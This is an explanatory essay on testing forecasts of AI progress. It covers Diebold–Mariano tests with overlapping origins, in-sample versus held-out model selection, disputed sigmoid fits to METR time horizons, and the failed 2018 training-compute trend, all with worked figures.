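A tester can learn more from a few outcomes by looking at where each one fell in its forecast distribution. GPT-6 Astra fell at the 98th percentile of the line's forecast, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell above the 99.9th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The expanding ECI line was too low at all eight of its origins, so all eight outcomes were above the forecast median. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. But the forecasts overlap, so one speed-up in progress could push several outcomes above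 the median together, and the true probability is much higher.

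## Comparing two methods with few origins and overlapping errors

Over the eight ECI origins, drift missed by 4.4 points on average and the expanding line by 6.5. One method nearly always beats the other in a backtest, even if the two would do equally well in the long run. The tester therefore needs to know how often chance alone would produce a 2.1-point gap, which depends on how much independent evidence the eight origins contain.

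### How overlap shrinks the sample

A twelve-month forecast made in January and another made in February have eleven months in common, so a surprise in June affects both errors. Suppose a series moves each month by a known drift plus independent noise. Each twelve-month error is then the sum of twelve monthly shocks, and two errors from origins k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/12. Two years of monthly origins give 24 errors. If each has variance σ², the variance of their average is

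(σ²/24) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/24)(1 − k/12)] = (σ²/24) × 10.0

where k runs from 1 to 11. The average is therefore only as precise as that of 24 / 10.0 = 2.4 independent errors. Weekly origins over the same two years would also be worth about 2.4. Squared errors are less strongly correlated, and 24 of them are worth about 3.4 independent ones if the shocks are normal.

The ECI origins have the same problem. Each forecast extends 306 days ahead, but the origins are 68 days apart on average, so any three of the eight forecast periods include at least two that overlap.

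### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test for comparing two sets of forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, describes it as a simple test of whether the loss difference, d, has a mean of zero. At each origin, d is one method's loss minus the other's. The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or something else, as long as the tester chooses it in advance.

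The expanding line's absolute error minus drift's at the eight ECI origins is 2.0, 6.4, 6.3, 2.4, 2.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −2.4. The average difference, d̄, is 2.11.

The next step is to estimate how much this average would vary by chance. For independent differences, the ordinary variance γ₀ would be enough. Forecasts h steps ahead overlap with their neighbours up to h − 1 origins away, so the test adds the autocovariances at those lags. The autocovariance γₖ is the sum of the products of deviations from d̄ at origins k apart, divided by n, the number of origins. The long-run variance is

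ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

The forecast horizon is about four and a half times the average gap between ECI origins, so take h = 4. This gives ω² = 8.41 + 2 × (4.18 + 1.43 − 1.31) = 17.0. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n) = 2.11 / √(17.0/8) = 1.45

In a large sample, DM would follow a standard normal distribution if the two methods had equal expected losses. A value at least 1.45 away from zero would then occur 15% of the time.

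Eight is not a large sample. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two corrections in 1997, which Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, include in their software for these tests. The tester multiplies DM by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 8 and h = 4, the factor is

√[(8 + 1 − 8 + 12/8) / 8] = √(2.5/8) = 0.56

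The corrected statistic is 0.81, and the p-value rises from 0.15 to 0.44.

The gaps between ECI origins are uneven, so values of h other than 4 are also reasonable. The June 2024 forecast period overlaps with the next four, and the December 2024 period overlaps with all five that follow it. The table shows the same eight differences under other values of h.

| h | Long-run variance | DM | p, normal | Correction factor | Corrected DM | p, t distribution |
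|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overlap ignored) | 8.4 | 2.06 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 1.93 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 1.74 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 2.77 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 7 | −0.1 | none | none | 0.18 | none | none |

A tester who ignored overlap and used the normal distribution would report that drift beat the line at the 5% level. One who allowed for the longest overlap but skipped the correction would report p = 0.006. With the correction, every version of the test that allows for overlap gives a p-value above 0.4.

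### When the variance estimate turns negative

The last row of the table has no test statistic because the estimated variance is negative. This can happen because the deviations from d̄ sum to zero. If the tester included all seven lags, the formula for ω² would equal the square of that sum divided by n, which is zero. The estimate must therefore fall towards zero as h approaches n, and it often goes below zero on the way.

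Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. For forecasts six steps ahead, it was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. In simulations that copied the design of a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts at a horizon of twelve quarters, it was negative about a third of the time.

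Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the test statistic infinite, so the test always rejects equal accuracy. In the worst simulated cases, a test with a nominal 10% error rate then rejected equal accuracy almost half the time when it was true. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative kept the error rate to about 16% or less, but the test then often missed real differences.

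### Fixed-smoothing tests

A different kind of variance estimate is never negative, but it is still noisy. Standard tests use normal critical values, on the assumption that this noise disappears as the sample grows. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) instead presents two versions of the test with critical values that allow for the noise.

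The fixed-b version gives each autocovariance a weight that declines to zero at a lag of M, the bandwidth. It treats b = M/n as constant even as the sample grows. The 5% critical value for a two-sided test is then

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

Shin and Schor's software would choose M = 4 for eight origins, so b is 0.5 and the critical value is 3.48 instead of 1.96. The ECI differences give a statistic of 1.52.

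The fixed-m version breaks the series of differences into waves of different lengths and estimates the variance from the m longest. The statistic follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of the sample size, rounded down, which is 2 for eight origins. For the ECI, this gives a statistic of 1.50 and p = 0.21. Harvey and colleagues find m = 1 more reliable for eight forecasts when the horizon exceeds three steps and errors are strongly autocorrelated. With m = 1, the p-value for the ECI rises to 0.37.

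These methods can overturn published results. Coroneo and Iacone compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US unemployment with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The standard statistic was 2.83, which would normally indicate a clear difference in accuracy. It included no autocovariances because the forecasts were for the current quarter, even though neighbouring loss differences had a correlation of 0.67. Including the weighted autocovariances reduced the statistic to 1.81, which was not significant even at the 10% level under fixed-b critical values.

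A smaller b or larger m gives the test more power to detect real differences but also causes more false rejections. For one-step-ahead forecasts with no overlap, Harvey and colleagues still recommend the 1997 correction, which had up to 35 percentage points more power than the fixed-m tests in their simulations.

### When one method contains the other

People who study AI trends often want to compare a straight line with a line that has a break in it. These methods are nested, because the broken line becomes the straight one if the break is zero. If the trend has no break, the broken line has extra coefficients to estimate and gains nothing from them.

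Suppose a forecaster has twelve equally spaced points scattered around a straight line with variance σ², and forecasts four steps ahead. A line fitted to all twelve points has an expected squared error of 1.71σ². If the forecaster allows for a break halfway and fits the line to only the last six points, the expected squared error is 3.58σ². The expected losses differ this much even though the true coefficients for the break are zero.

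Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, therefore separate two questions. The first is whether the extra coefficients are really zero, or equivalently, which method would forecast better with unlimited data. The second is which method forecasts better with the data available. A test of the first question can favour the larger method even when the smaller one had the lower error in the backtest. In the twelve-point example, a real change of slope after the sixth point would have to exceed about 0.47σ per step for the broken line to forecast better than the single line.

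For the first question, one of the statistics that Clark and McCracken list adjusts the loss difference. With e₁ and f₁ for the smaller method's error and forecast, and e₂ and f₂ for the larger method's, it averages

e₁² − [e₂² − (f₁ − f₂)²]

If the smaller method is correct, its error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, so the larger method's expected squared error is higher by the average of (f₁ − f₂)². The adjustment removes this extra error from the comparison. The adjusted statistic is therefore the wrong one for choosing which method to use next year, because the larger method's forecasts will still have the extra error.

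The standard test also has trouble here because, without a break, the two forecasts become identical as data accumulate, leaving almost no difference in loss to test. Clark, in *DMARIANO*, a forum thread about forecasting software, explains that the test tends to be conservative at short horizons. Rejecting the smaller method in favour of the larger one is therefore a good sign for the larger one, but a failure to reject is much less informative.

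Giacomini and White developed an approach to the second question in 2006. They compare whole forecasting methods, including the window and the noise in the estimated coefficients, so a line fitted to the last five records and one fitted to the last ten count as different methods. Coroneo and Iacone use this framework to justify applying the Diebold–Mariano test to fitted curves, nested or not. The framework requires the amount of data in each fit to stay bounded. A sliding window meets this condition, but an expanding window does not, because it adds data as the origin moves, making the estimated coefficients more precise. Diebold thinks using an expanding window may matter little in practice for the test's validity, although he argues against using the test to choose between methods.

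### How little a small test can detect

A sign test counts how often each method was closer to the outcome, so it needs no variance estimate. With five independent origins, the most extreme result is that one method wins all five. If the methods are equally good, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the test cannot reach the 5% level. With two independent origins, the p-value cannot go below 0.5.

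If one method would be closer to the outcome 80% of the time, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level needs twenty independent origins to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many origins 306 days apart would take about seventeen years.

Tests that use the size of the errors do better if the methods differ greatly, but they also need more data than most backtests have. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how large the ratio of two methods' mean squared errors must be to reach the 5% level. With ten errors from each method, all independent, the ratio must be at least 3.18. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.9, a ratio of 1.69 is enough, because the methods share much of their error. Autocorrelation raises the required ratio again, to 2.31 if each method's neighbouring errors also have a correlation of 0.9.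 Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically takes more than 100 test observations to establish.

On the ECI, the expanding line's mean squared error is 1.77 times that of drift, and the two methods' errors have a correlation of about 0.9. Ashley's figures for ten observations suggest that this ratio would be barely significant without autocorrelation and far from significant with strong autocorrelation.

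Shin and Schor's simulations show what happens with 25 forecasts made twelve steps ahead. These are the shares of simulations in which tests at the 5% level rejected equal accuracy when it was true:

| Test | False rejections |
|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano, normal critical values | 35% |
| With the 1997 correction | 13% |
| Fixed-b | 8% |
| Cosine-based fixed-smoothing test | 5% |

The last two tests have acceptable error rates but almost no power. Shin and Schor adjusted the critical values so that every test had a 5% false-rejection rate, then simulated methods that differed. One difference that the main tests detected over 70% of the time with 1,000 forecasts was detected only 3–5% of the time with 25, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

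A change in the pace of progress can make the comparison even less reliable. Diebold's one assumption is that the loss difference is stationary, which means its mean doesn't shift over time. On the ECI, drift did better in 2024 and the line did better in October 2025. If this reflects a real shift, the test treats part of it as noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that such shifts inflate the variance estimate, which can hide real differences. A non-significant result on AI data is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equally good.

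### Substitutes for the standard test

The block bootstrap resamples runs of neighbouring loss differences, which keeps their autocorrelation, and uses the resamples to set critical values. It worked about as well as fixed-smoothing methods in Coroneo and Iacone's simulations, but their smallest sample had 40 forecasts. With eight ECI origins and blocks of four, each resample contains two blocks. Even if blocks can wrap around from the last origin to the first, there are only 36 combinations, and most include some differences twice.

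A simpler method divides the origins into blocks and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. For the ECI, the average loss difference is 4.3 points over the first four origins and −0.05 over the last four, which gives p = 0.51. In Shin and Schor's simulations, a test with two blocks had a false-rejection rate close to 5%, but even with 1,000 forecasts it detected real differences less than 20% of the time on average.

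Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, try to get more origins from a short series. They start forecasting as early as possible and give less weight to early errors, when the coefficients are least certain. For a line fitted to equally spaced points and forecasting one step ahead, the squared error after three points would get about 41% of the weight of the one after twelve. In their simulations, this made tests of equal accuracy more reliable. But the weights are based on the assumption that the fitted equation is correct throughout. On the ECI, they would reduce the influence of the forecasts from 2024, which contain the only change of pace in the data.

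Dropping one origin at a time shows whether the comparison depends on a single result. Drift's average advantage over the line stays between 1.5 and 2.8 points whichever origin is left out, but each time, neighbouring origins with overlapping errors remain in the sample. Dropping all three 2024 origins cuts the advantage to 0.4 points. It is therefore better to leave out whole periods. The exercise gives no p-value, so it is best treated as a check on which origins the result depends on.

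Pooling several AI series adds little information because their errors are far from independent. If the loss differences had a correlation of 0.5 across series, pooling ten series would raise the effective number of independent periods from two to only about 3.6. A tester who pools series should scale the errors, average the loss differences across series at each origin, and test those averages. Ten series with eight origins then count as eight overlapping observations rather than eighty.

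With so few origins, reporting the differences without a test is often most useful. For the ECI, a tester could report that drift's average error was 2.1 points lower over eight origins, that at most two of the forecast periods were free of overlap, and that nearly all the advantage came from forecasts made in 2024. Readers would then have some reason to prefer drift if they expect another jump like the one to o1-mini, but not if they expect steady growth.

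## Whether held-out tests reveal more than a good fit

Eight overlapping origins were too few to show whether drift forecasts the ECI better than a fitted line. Some econometricians would blame the test, because holding out data leaves less to fit. They argue that a tester can learn more by comparing how well the curves fit the whole series. Others reply that a close fit is weak evidence of a good forecast.

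### Why a close fit can mislead

Least squares always fits the data at least as closely as the true curve would, because it chooses whatever coefficients come closest. Write ε for the noise at each date and δ for the gap between the fitted curve and the true one. For a curve that is linear in its coefficients, the sum of squared errors on the data used for the fit is

Σ(ε − δ)² = Σε² − Σδ²

Now apply the same fitted curve to a new sample with fresh noise ε′ at the same dates. The new noise has nothing to do with δ, so the expected sum is

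Σε′² + Σδ²

A forecaster should expect to lose on new data whatever they gained by fitting noise. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, proved a general version of this for large samples. It follows that if several methods are equally good, the one with the best fit tends to forecast worst, because it has the largest Σδ². A single useless coefficient typically lowers the sum of squared errors by about 0.45 times the noise variance. Trying twenty unrelated ones and keeping the best typically lowers it by about 4.5 times the noise variance.

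The Nordhaus law of technology costs, for example, fitted past costs well but forecast erratically. The most famous case is *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), in which Meese and Rogoff used the leading economic equations to forecast the dollar's exchange rate up to a year ahead. The equations did no better than assuming that the rate would stay where it was, even with the actual later values of their explanatory variables.

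Overfitting only partly explains such failures. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, emphasises that relationships change. Most equations that once predicted the extra return on shares, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later predicted it less accurately than the historical average did. A series of held-out errors shows when a method stopped working, which a fit to the full period can hide. Rossi therefore recommends looking at accuracy period by period.

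### Why splitting the sample can be worse

Diebold accepts held-out errors as a way to compare forecasts that people have actually made. He objects to using them to decide which equation describes the data better, because full-sample tests do that with more power. The standard F test, which uses every observation, is the most powerful test available when one linear equation contains the other, the larger one is true, and the errors are normal. Bayesian comparisons also use the full sample.

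Splitting a short series greatly weakens both the fit and the test. Holding out the last four of fifteen equally spaced points makes the standard error of a fitted slope 60% larger and leaves only four forecast errors for judging the fitted trend.

Economists often found that a variable predicted well in-sample but not out-of-sample, and concluded that the in-sample result was spurious. In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2004) showed that the lower power of out-of-sample tests could explain this pattern. They also argued that holding out data gives no special protection against data mining, because someone who tries fifty predictors can search for the best held-out result as easily as for the best fit. Diebold adds that the same person can also search over the split date.

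### Penalising the fit

The alternative that Diebold prefers is to fit every curve to all the data and then penalise each one for its coefficients. The two usual penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood)

BIC = k ln T − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here k is the number of estimated coefficients, T is the number of observations, and the likelihood is the probability density that the fitted curve gives to the data. The preferred curve has the lowest value. If the errors are normal with equal variance, ranking curves by AIC is equivalent to ranking them by in-sample mean squared error multiplied by e^(2k/T). For BIC, the multiplier is T^(k/T). With fifteen points, an extra coefficient must cut the mean squared error by at least 12% to lower AIC and 17% to lower BIC. A common small-sample correction to AIC raises the 12%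 to about 22% when going from two coefficients to three.

If the true curve is among the candidates, BIC will almost certainly select it given enough data. AIC is better suited to the more realistic case in which every candidate is wrong and the forecaster wants the closest approximation.

Stone showed in 1977 that AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation make the same choice in large samples. BIC behaves like cross-validation that leaves out a much larger share of the data, about six points in fifteen by one standard formula. A rolling-origin test that forecasts one step ahead and averages the squared errors can, like BIC, find the true curve given enough data. Diebold objects that the test takes more work than BIC and probably does worse in small samples.

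The link to leave-one-out also shows a weakness of AIC for trends. AIC estimates the error at dates like those in the sample, which mostly means interpolation. For a line fitted to twelve equally spaced points with noise variance σ², the expected squared error is about 1.17σ² at such dates and about 1.71σ² four steps past the last point, even if the trend never changes.

### Which assumptions hold for fifteen points

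Diebold's argument about wasted data clearly applies to AI series, but the conditions that make full-sample tests optimal mostly do not hold for them. Nobody believes that capability follows an exact straight line or logistic curve, and measurement errors in time horizons are much larger for recent AI models than for older ones. Growth may also have changed during the series, and Diebold acknowledges that how to compare equations when such changes occur is still an open problem.

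In June 2024, for example, a line fitted to the five ECI records so far had a mean squared error of 0.92. Multiplying that error by AIC's penalty and taking the square root gives an expected forecast error of 1.4 points. Ten months later, the line was 16.5 points too low.

But a held-out test in June 2024 would have given no warning either, because all five records came from the slow period. Holding out data can reveal a change of pace only if the change falls inside the test period. Those who favour held-out tests must assume that the future will differ from the past in roughly the way the held-out data differed from the rest.

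For a series this short, it therefore seems best to use each method for a narrower purpose. AIC can show whether an extra coefficient is worth including, provided the curves share a sensible error scale. Held-out data can show whether a curve fails badly when extended, but neither method can rule out a future change in the trend.

### Scaling laws as a cleaner test

A scaling law is a formula for how a network's error falls as it gets more training data, parameters or compute. Researchers don't have to wait years to test whether it extrapolates, because they can fit it to small training runs and then check it on larger ones.

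A made-up example shows why a good fit is not enough. Suppose the true error is 0.1 + 0.9/√x, where x is the size of the run, so it never falls below 0.1. A tester measures the error at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and fits a power law with no floor, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The line comes within 2% of every point and explains 99.9% of the variance in log error. At size 1,024 it predicts an error of 0.059, less than half the true value of 0.128.

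Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by how accurately they predict larger runs instead of by their fit, and released a benchmark of 90 tasks for doing so. They also proposed a formula that allows for error to start at chance level and level off at a floor, and found that it generally extrapolated better than simpler power laws.

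Caballero, Gupta and colleagues soon overtook that result on the same benchmark. Their paper, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), tested a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and none for the formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. So a flexible curve can beat simpler ones in held-out tests if there are enough clean data to estimate its coefficients.

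Later results have been mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined whether a network's loss in training predicts its performance on practical tasks, and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent search for formulas using more than 5,000 training experiments. The agent's formulas extrapolated more accurately than the established human ones on every task tested.

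Release-date trends lack most of these advantages. A laboratory can check a scaling law by training another large network, but there is only one history of AI progress against which to test a release-date trend.

### A sigmoid through fifteen METR points

The dispute over METR time horizons shows what can go wrong when only the fit is available. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid (logistic curve) to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 AI models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper.

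The comparison is uneven because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR's exponential minimises squared errors in the logarithm of minutes. The sigmoid also has three coefficients instead of two. It becomes an exponential when its ceiling is infinitely distant, so it can never fit worse than the exponential on the same criterion.

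The paper used time horizons from METR's older task suite, and refitting both curves to those horizons separates the two effects. The refitted sigmoid's error is 27.5, almost exactly the published value.

| Curve | Errors that the fit minimises | Mean squared error, in square minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Logarithm of minutes | about 350 |
| Exponential | Minutes | about 90 |
| Sigmoid | Minutes | 27.5 |

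About 80% of the sigmoid's advantage disappears once the exponential is also fitted in minutes. The paper's own results also suggest that the fitting method affects the error. A more flexible exponential in the paper, with separate terms for basic and reasoning abilities, should fit at least as well as METR's. But its squared error is 2,875, more than eight times as large as METR's, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks.

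Measuring squared errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to recent AI models. The last four (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) are all above the log-fitted exponential and account for about 96% of its squared error. The exponential scored badly because recent progress was faster than its trend, so its score is not a good reason to conclude that progress is levelling off.

The sigmoid's failures on early AI models add very little to its total error. The refitted curve gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR measured about 5 minutes. For GPT-2, the curve's estimate is too low by a factor of more than ten thousand. On a log scale, a sigmoid can only bend downwards, while these fifteen points bend slightly upwards, so the best-fitting sigmoid on that scale is just the exponential.

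AIC and BIC would not have revealed the problem. The sigmoid's error in minutes is about 70% below that of the refitted exponential, far more than is needed to offset either penalty. Both criteria correct for the third coefficient, but they assume that a ten-minute error is equally likely for GPT-2 and GPT-5.

A held-out test in late 2025 would not have settled the choice between an exponential and a sigmoid either. For the eleven AI models released by February 2025, the typical error is 2.3 minutes for an exponential fitted on a scale of minutes and 2.5 minutes for a sigmoid with its ceiling fixed at 200 minutes. The two curves forecast about 205 and 130 minutes for November 2025, and METR measured 162, nearly midway between them. An exponential fitted to the same eleven points in logs forecasts only 95 minutes, so the choice of scale changed the forecast more than the choice of curve did.

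### The ceiling it implied

Ge and colleagues do not state the sigmoid's ceiling, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The inflection point falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists their time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. Interpolating between these gives about 103 minutes, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes. The refitted curve has a ceiling of 207 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

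METR had already measured an AI model above this ceiling. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results. METR (2026) estimates the model's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval includes the ceiling, so this result alone did not refute the curve. But adding it to the fit removes the evidence of a slowdown, because an exponential then fits the time horizons in minutes better than even a sigmoid with a 400-minute ceiling. This supports METR's objection that the estimated ceiling is unstable.

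The next estimates were clearly above the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was above the ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, more than ten times the ceiling.

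Ge and colleagues were cautious about their result. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not trying to produce a rigorous forecast. They acknowledged that all their comparisons were in-sample, that their curves had more coefficients, and that the different fitting criteria made the comparison unfair. They also asked researchers to check which curves forecast better as new data arrived. The conference version has a more confident title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

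They based their main argument for a slowdown on a different model from the simple sigmoid. In this model, capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. Progress can look exponential while new techniques take over from old ones, but it levels off when new ones stop arriving. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. The model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026, so no backtest on the data then available could have distinguished between the two.

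The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats the simple sigmoid as a prime example of calling a slowdown too early. It suggests that a forecaster who does not understand what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Dating the trend from 2019, it gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years (1 − 7/(7 + 2)). But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks that reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024 would have put the chance at nearly 60% in February 2026.

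### Four trajectories with the same fit

A forum analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids choosing between minutes and logs by fitting curves directly to the AI models' successes and failures on tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, and tries four shapes for ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in time horizons. The quadratic curve bends upward from that line, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the fourth shape levels off at a ceiling.

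The analysis scores each shape by how much probability it gives to a result when that result is left out of the fit. The total log scores differ by at most about 6 points, and the shape with a ceiling does about as well as the others. Their forecasts are very different. These are the average predicted dates for reaching two 50% time horizons, with 95% intervals:

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
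|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| With a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The intervals for each shape leave out the uncertainty about which shape is right. They are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact, an acknowledged limitation.

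A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a power law that speeds up slightly would fit best over the whole period. With all the data, the scores differed by only about 3 points, but the older AI models introduced a visible bend that none of the smooth shapes followed well. Korenblit then fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. When Korenblit combined this broken line with a single straight line to best predict left-out results, the broken line received 64% of the weight. That is some evidence that the pace changed, but not much for such a large difference in slope.

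The result is weak partly because the test leaves out individual attempts. If one attempt by GPT-5 is missing, its attempts at other tasks still show how capable it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Testing the trend would require leaving out every attempt by the latest AI models.

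## Testing trends in training compute

Researchers have published growth rates for training compute since 2018, so this series allows genuine forecast tests as well as backtests. Each publication date can serve as a forecast origin, with later AI models as the hold-out data.

The first widely cited trend came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021 Lyzhov argued that later models had fallen far below this trend. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues summarised both analyses and fitted new trends to a much larger dataset. Epoch AI has since updated the estimates. The table converts all the results to annual growth.

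| Trend | Data | AI models included | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time | 11.5× | None |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 2018–2020 | The same, plus seven later ones | Under 1.4× | None |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | 72 "regular-scale" milestones | 4.3× | 2.5–6.9× (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2015–2022 | 16 "large-scale" milestones | 2.3× | 1.6–3.0× (95%) |
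| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | All notable models | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | Top ten by compute at release | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–2024 | Top ten by compute at release | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5× | 4–6× (90%) |

### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

The 2018 trend runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. OpenAI put AlexNet's compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero's at 300,000 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Extending the trend to GPT-4's release takes four steps:

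1. AlphaGo Zero used 0.0058 × 300,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, in March 2023, which allows 65 / 3.4 = 19.1 doublings.
3. Compute should therefore have grown by a factor of 2^19.1 ≈ 560,000.
4. The forecast is 1.5 × 10²³ × 560,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast is about 4,200 times the estimate. The naive forecast is closer, too low by a factor of about 130. Damping would have helped far more here than it did on the ECI. Halving the predicted growth in the logarithm of compute gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than six times the estimate.

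Errors in the compute estimates cannot explain the miss. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3, and Epoch AI's widest grade allows errors of up to a factor of 31. If AlphaGo Zero used a third of its estimate and GPT-4 used 31 times its estimate, the forecast would still be 45 times too high.

The growth rate was much less certain than a single doubling time suggests. When Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend from AlexNet to December 2017 with 31 AI models, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero across that interval gives 2 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for March 2023. Even the low end is about eleven times GPT-4's estimated compute.

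OpenAI thought the trend in training compute could last "several more years", and warned that past trends alone could not show how long it would last. It did not forecast GPT-4's compute.

### What a forecaster could have known

Much of the early growth came from using more chips, which was cheap at first because companies could often use chips they had already bought to run AI products. AlexNet trained on two chips for five or six days. By early 2017, one of the larger projects on OpenAI's list, a search for better network designs, used 800 chips for 28 days. It took about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, with 400 times as many chips running about 5 times as long, each only 2.7 times as fast. Epoch AI later suggested, without much confidence, that growth slowed once runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

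The cost of continuing the trend was easy to work out in 2018. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars. If that hardware cost $5 million and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the trend implied a $1 billion cluster by spring 2020 and a $430 billion one by March 2023. The 2023 cluster alone would have taken over 40% of the world's annual hardware budget, which OpenAI estimated at $1 trillion. In July 2018, Carey (2018) examined how long such growth could remain affordable in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

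The trend also ended on two outliers, AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which, unlike most AI systems, generated huge numbers of simulated games to learn from. For the seven large-scale systems from late 2015 to the end of 2017, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.0 months and an R² of 0.95. The doubling time for the next 15 was 8.7 months, so the trend fit the data closely just before growth slowed sharply. AlphaGo Zero's high compute explains only a small part of the forecast's error, because a forecast starting from a tenth of that compute would still have been 420 times too high.

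Comparing the trend with known training runs would have exposed the failure within two years. In November 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis and repeated the 3.4-month doubling time for the years since 2012. By then the trend implied training runs with about 160 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, but no known run had used even twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

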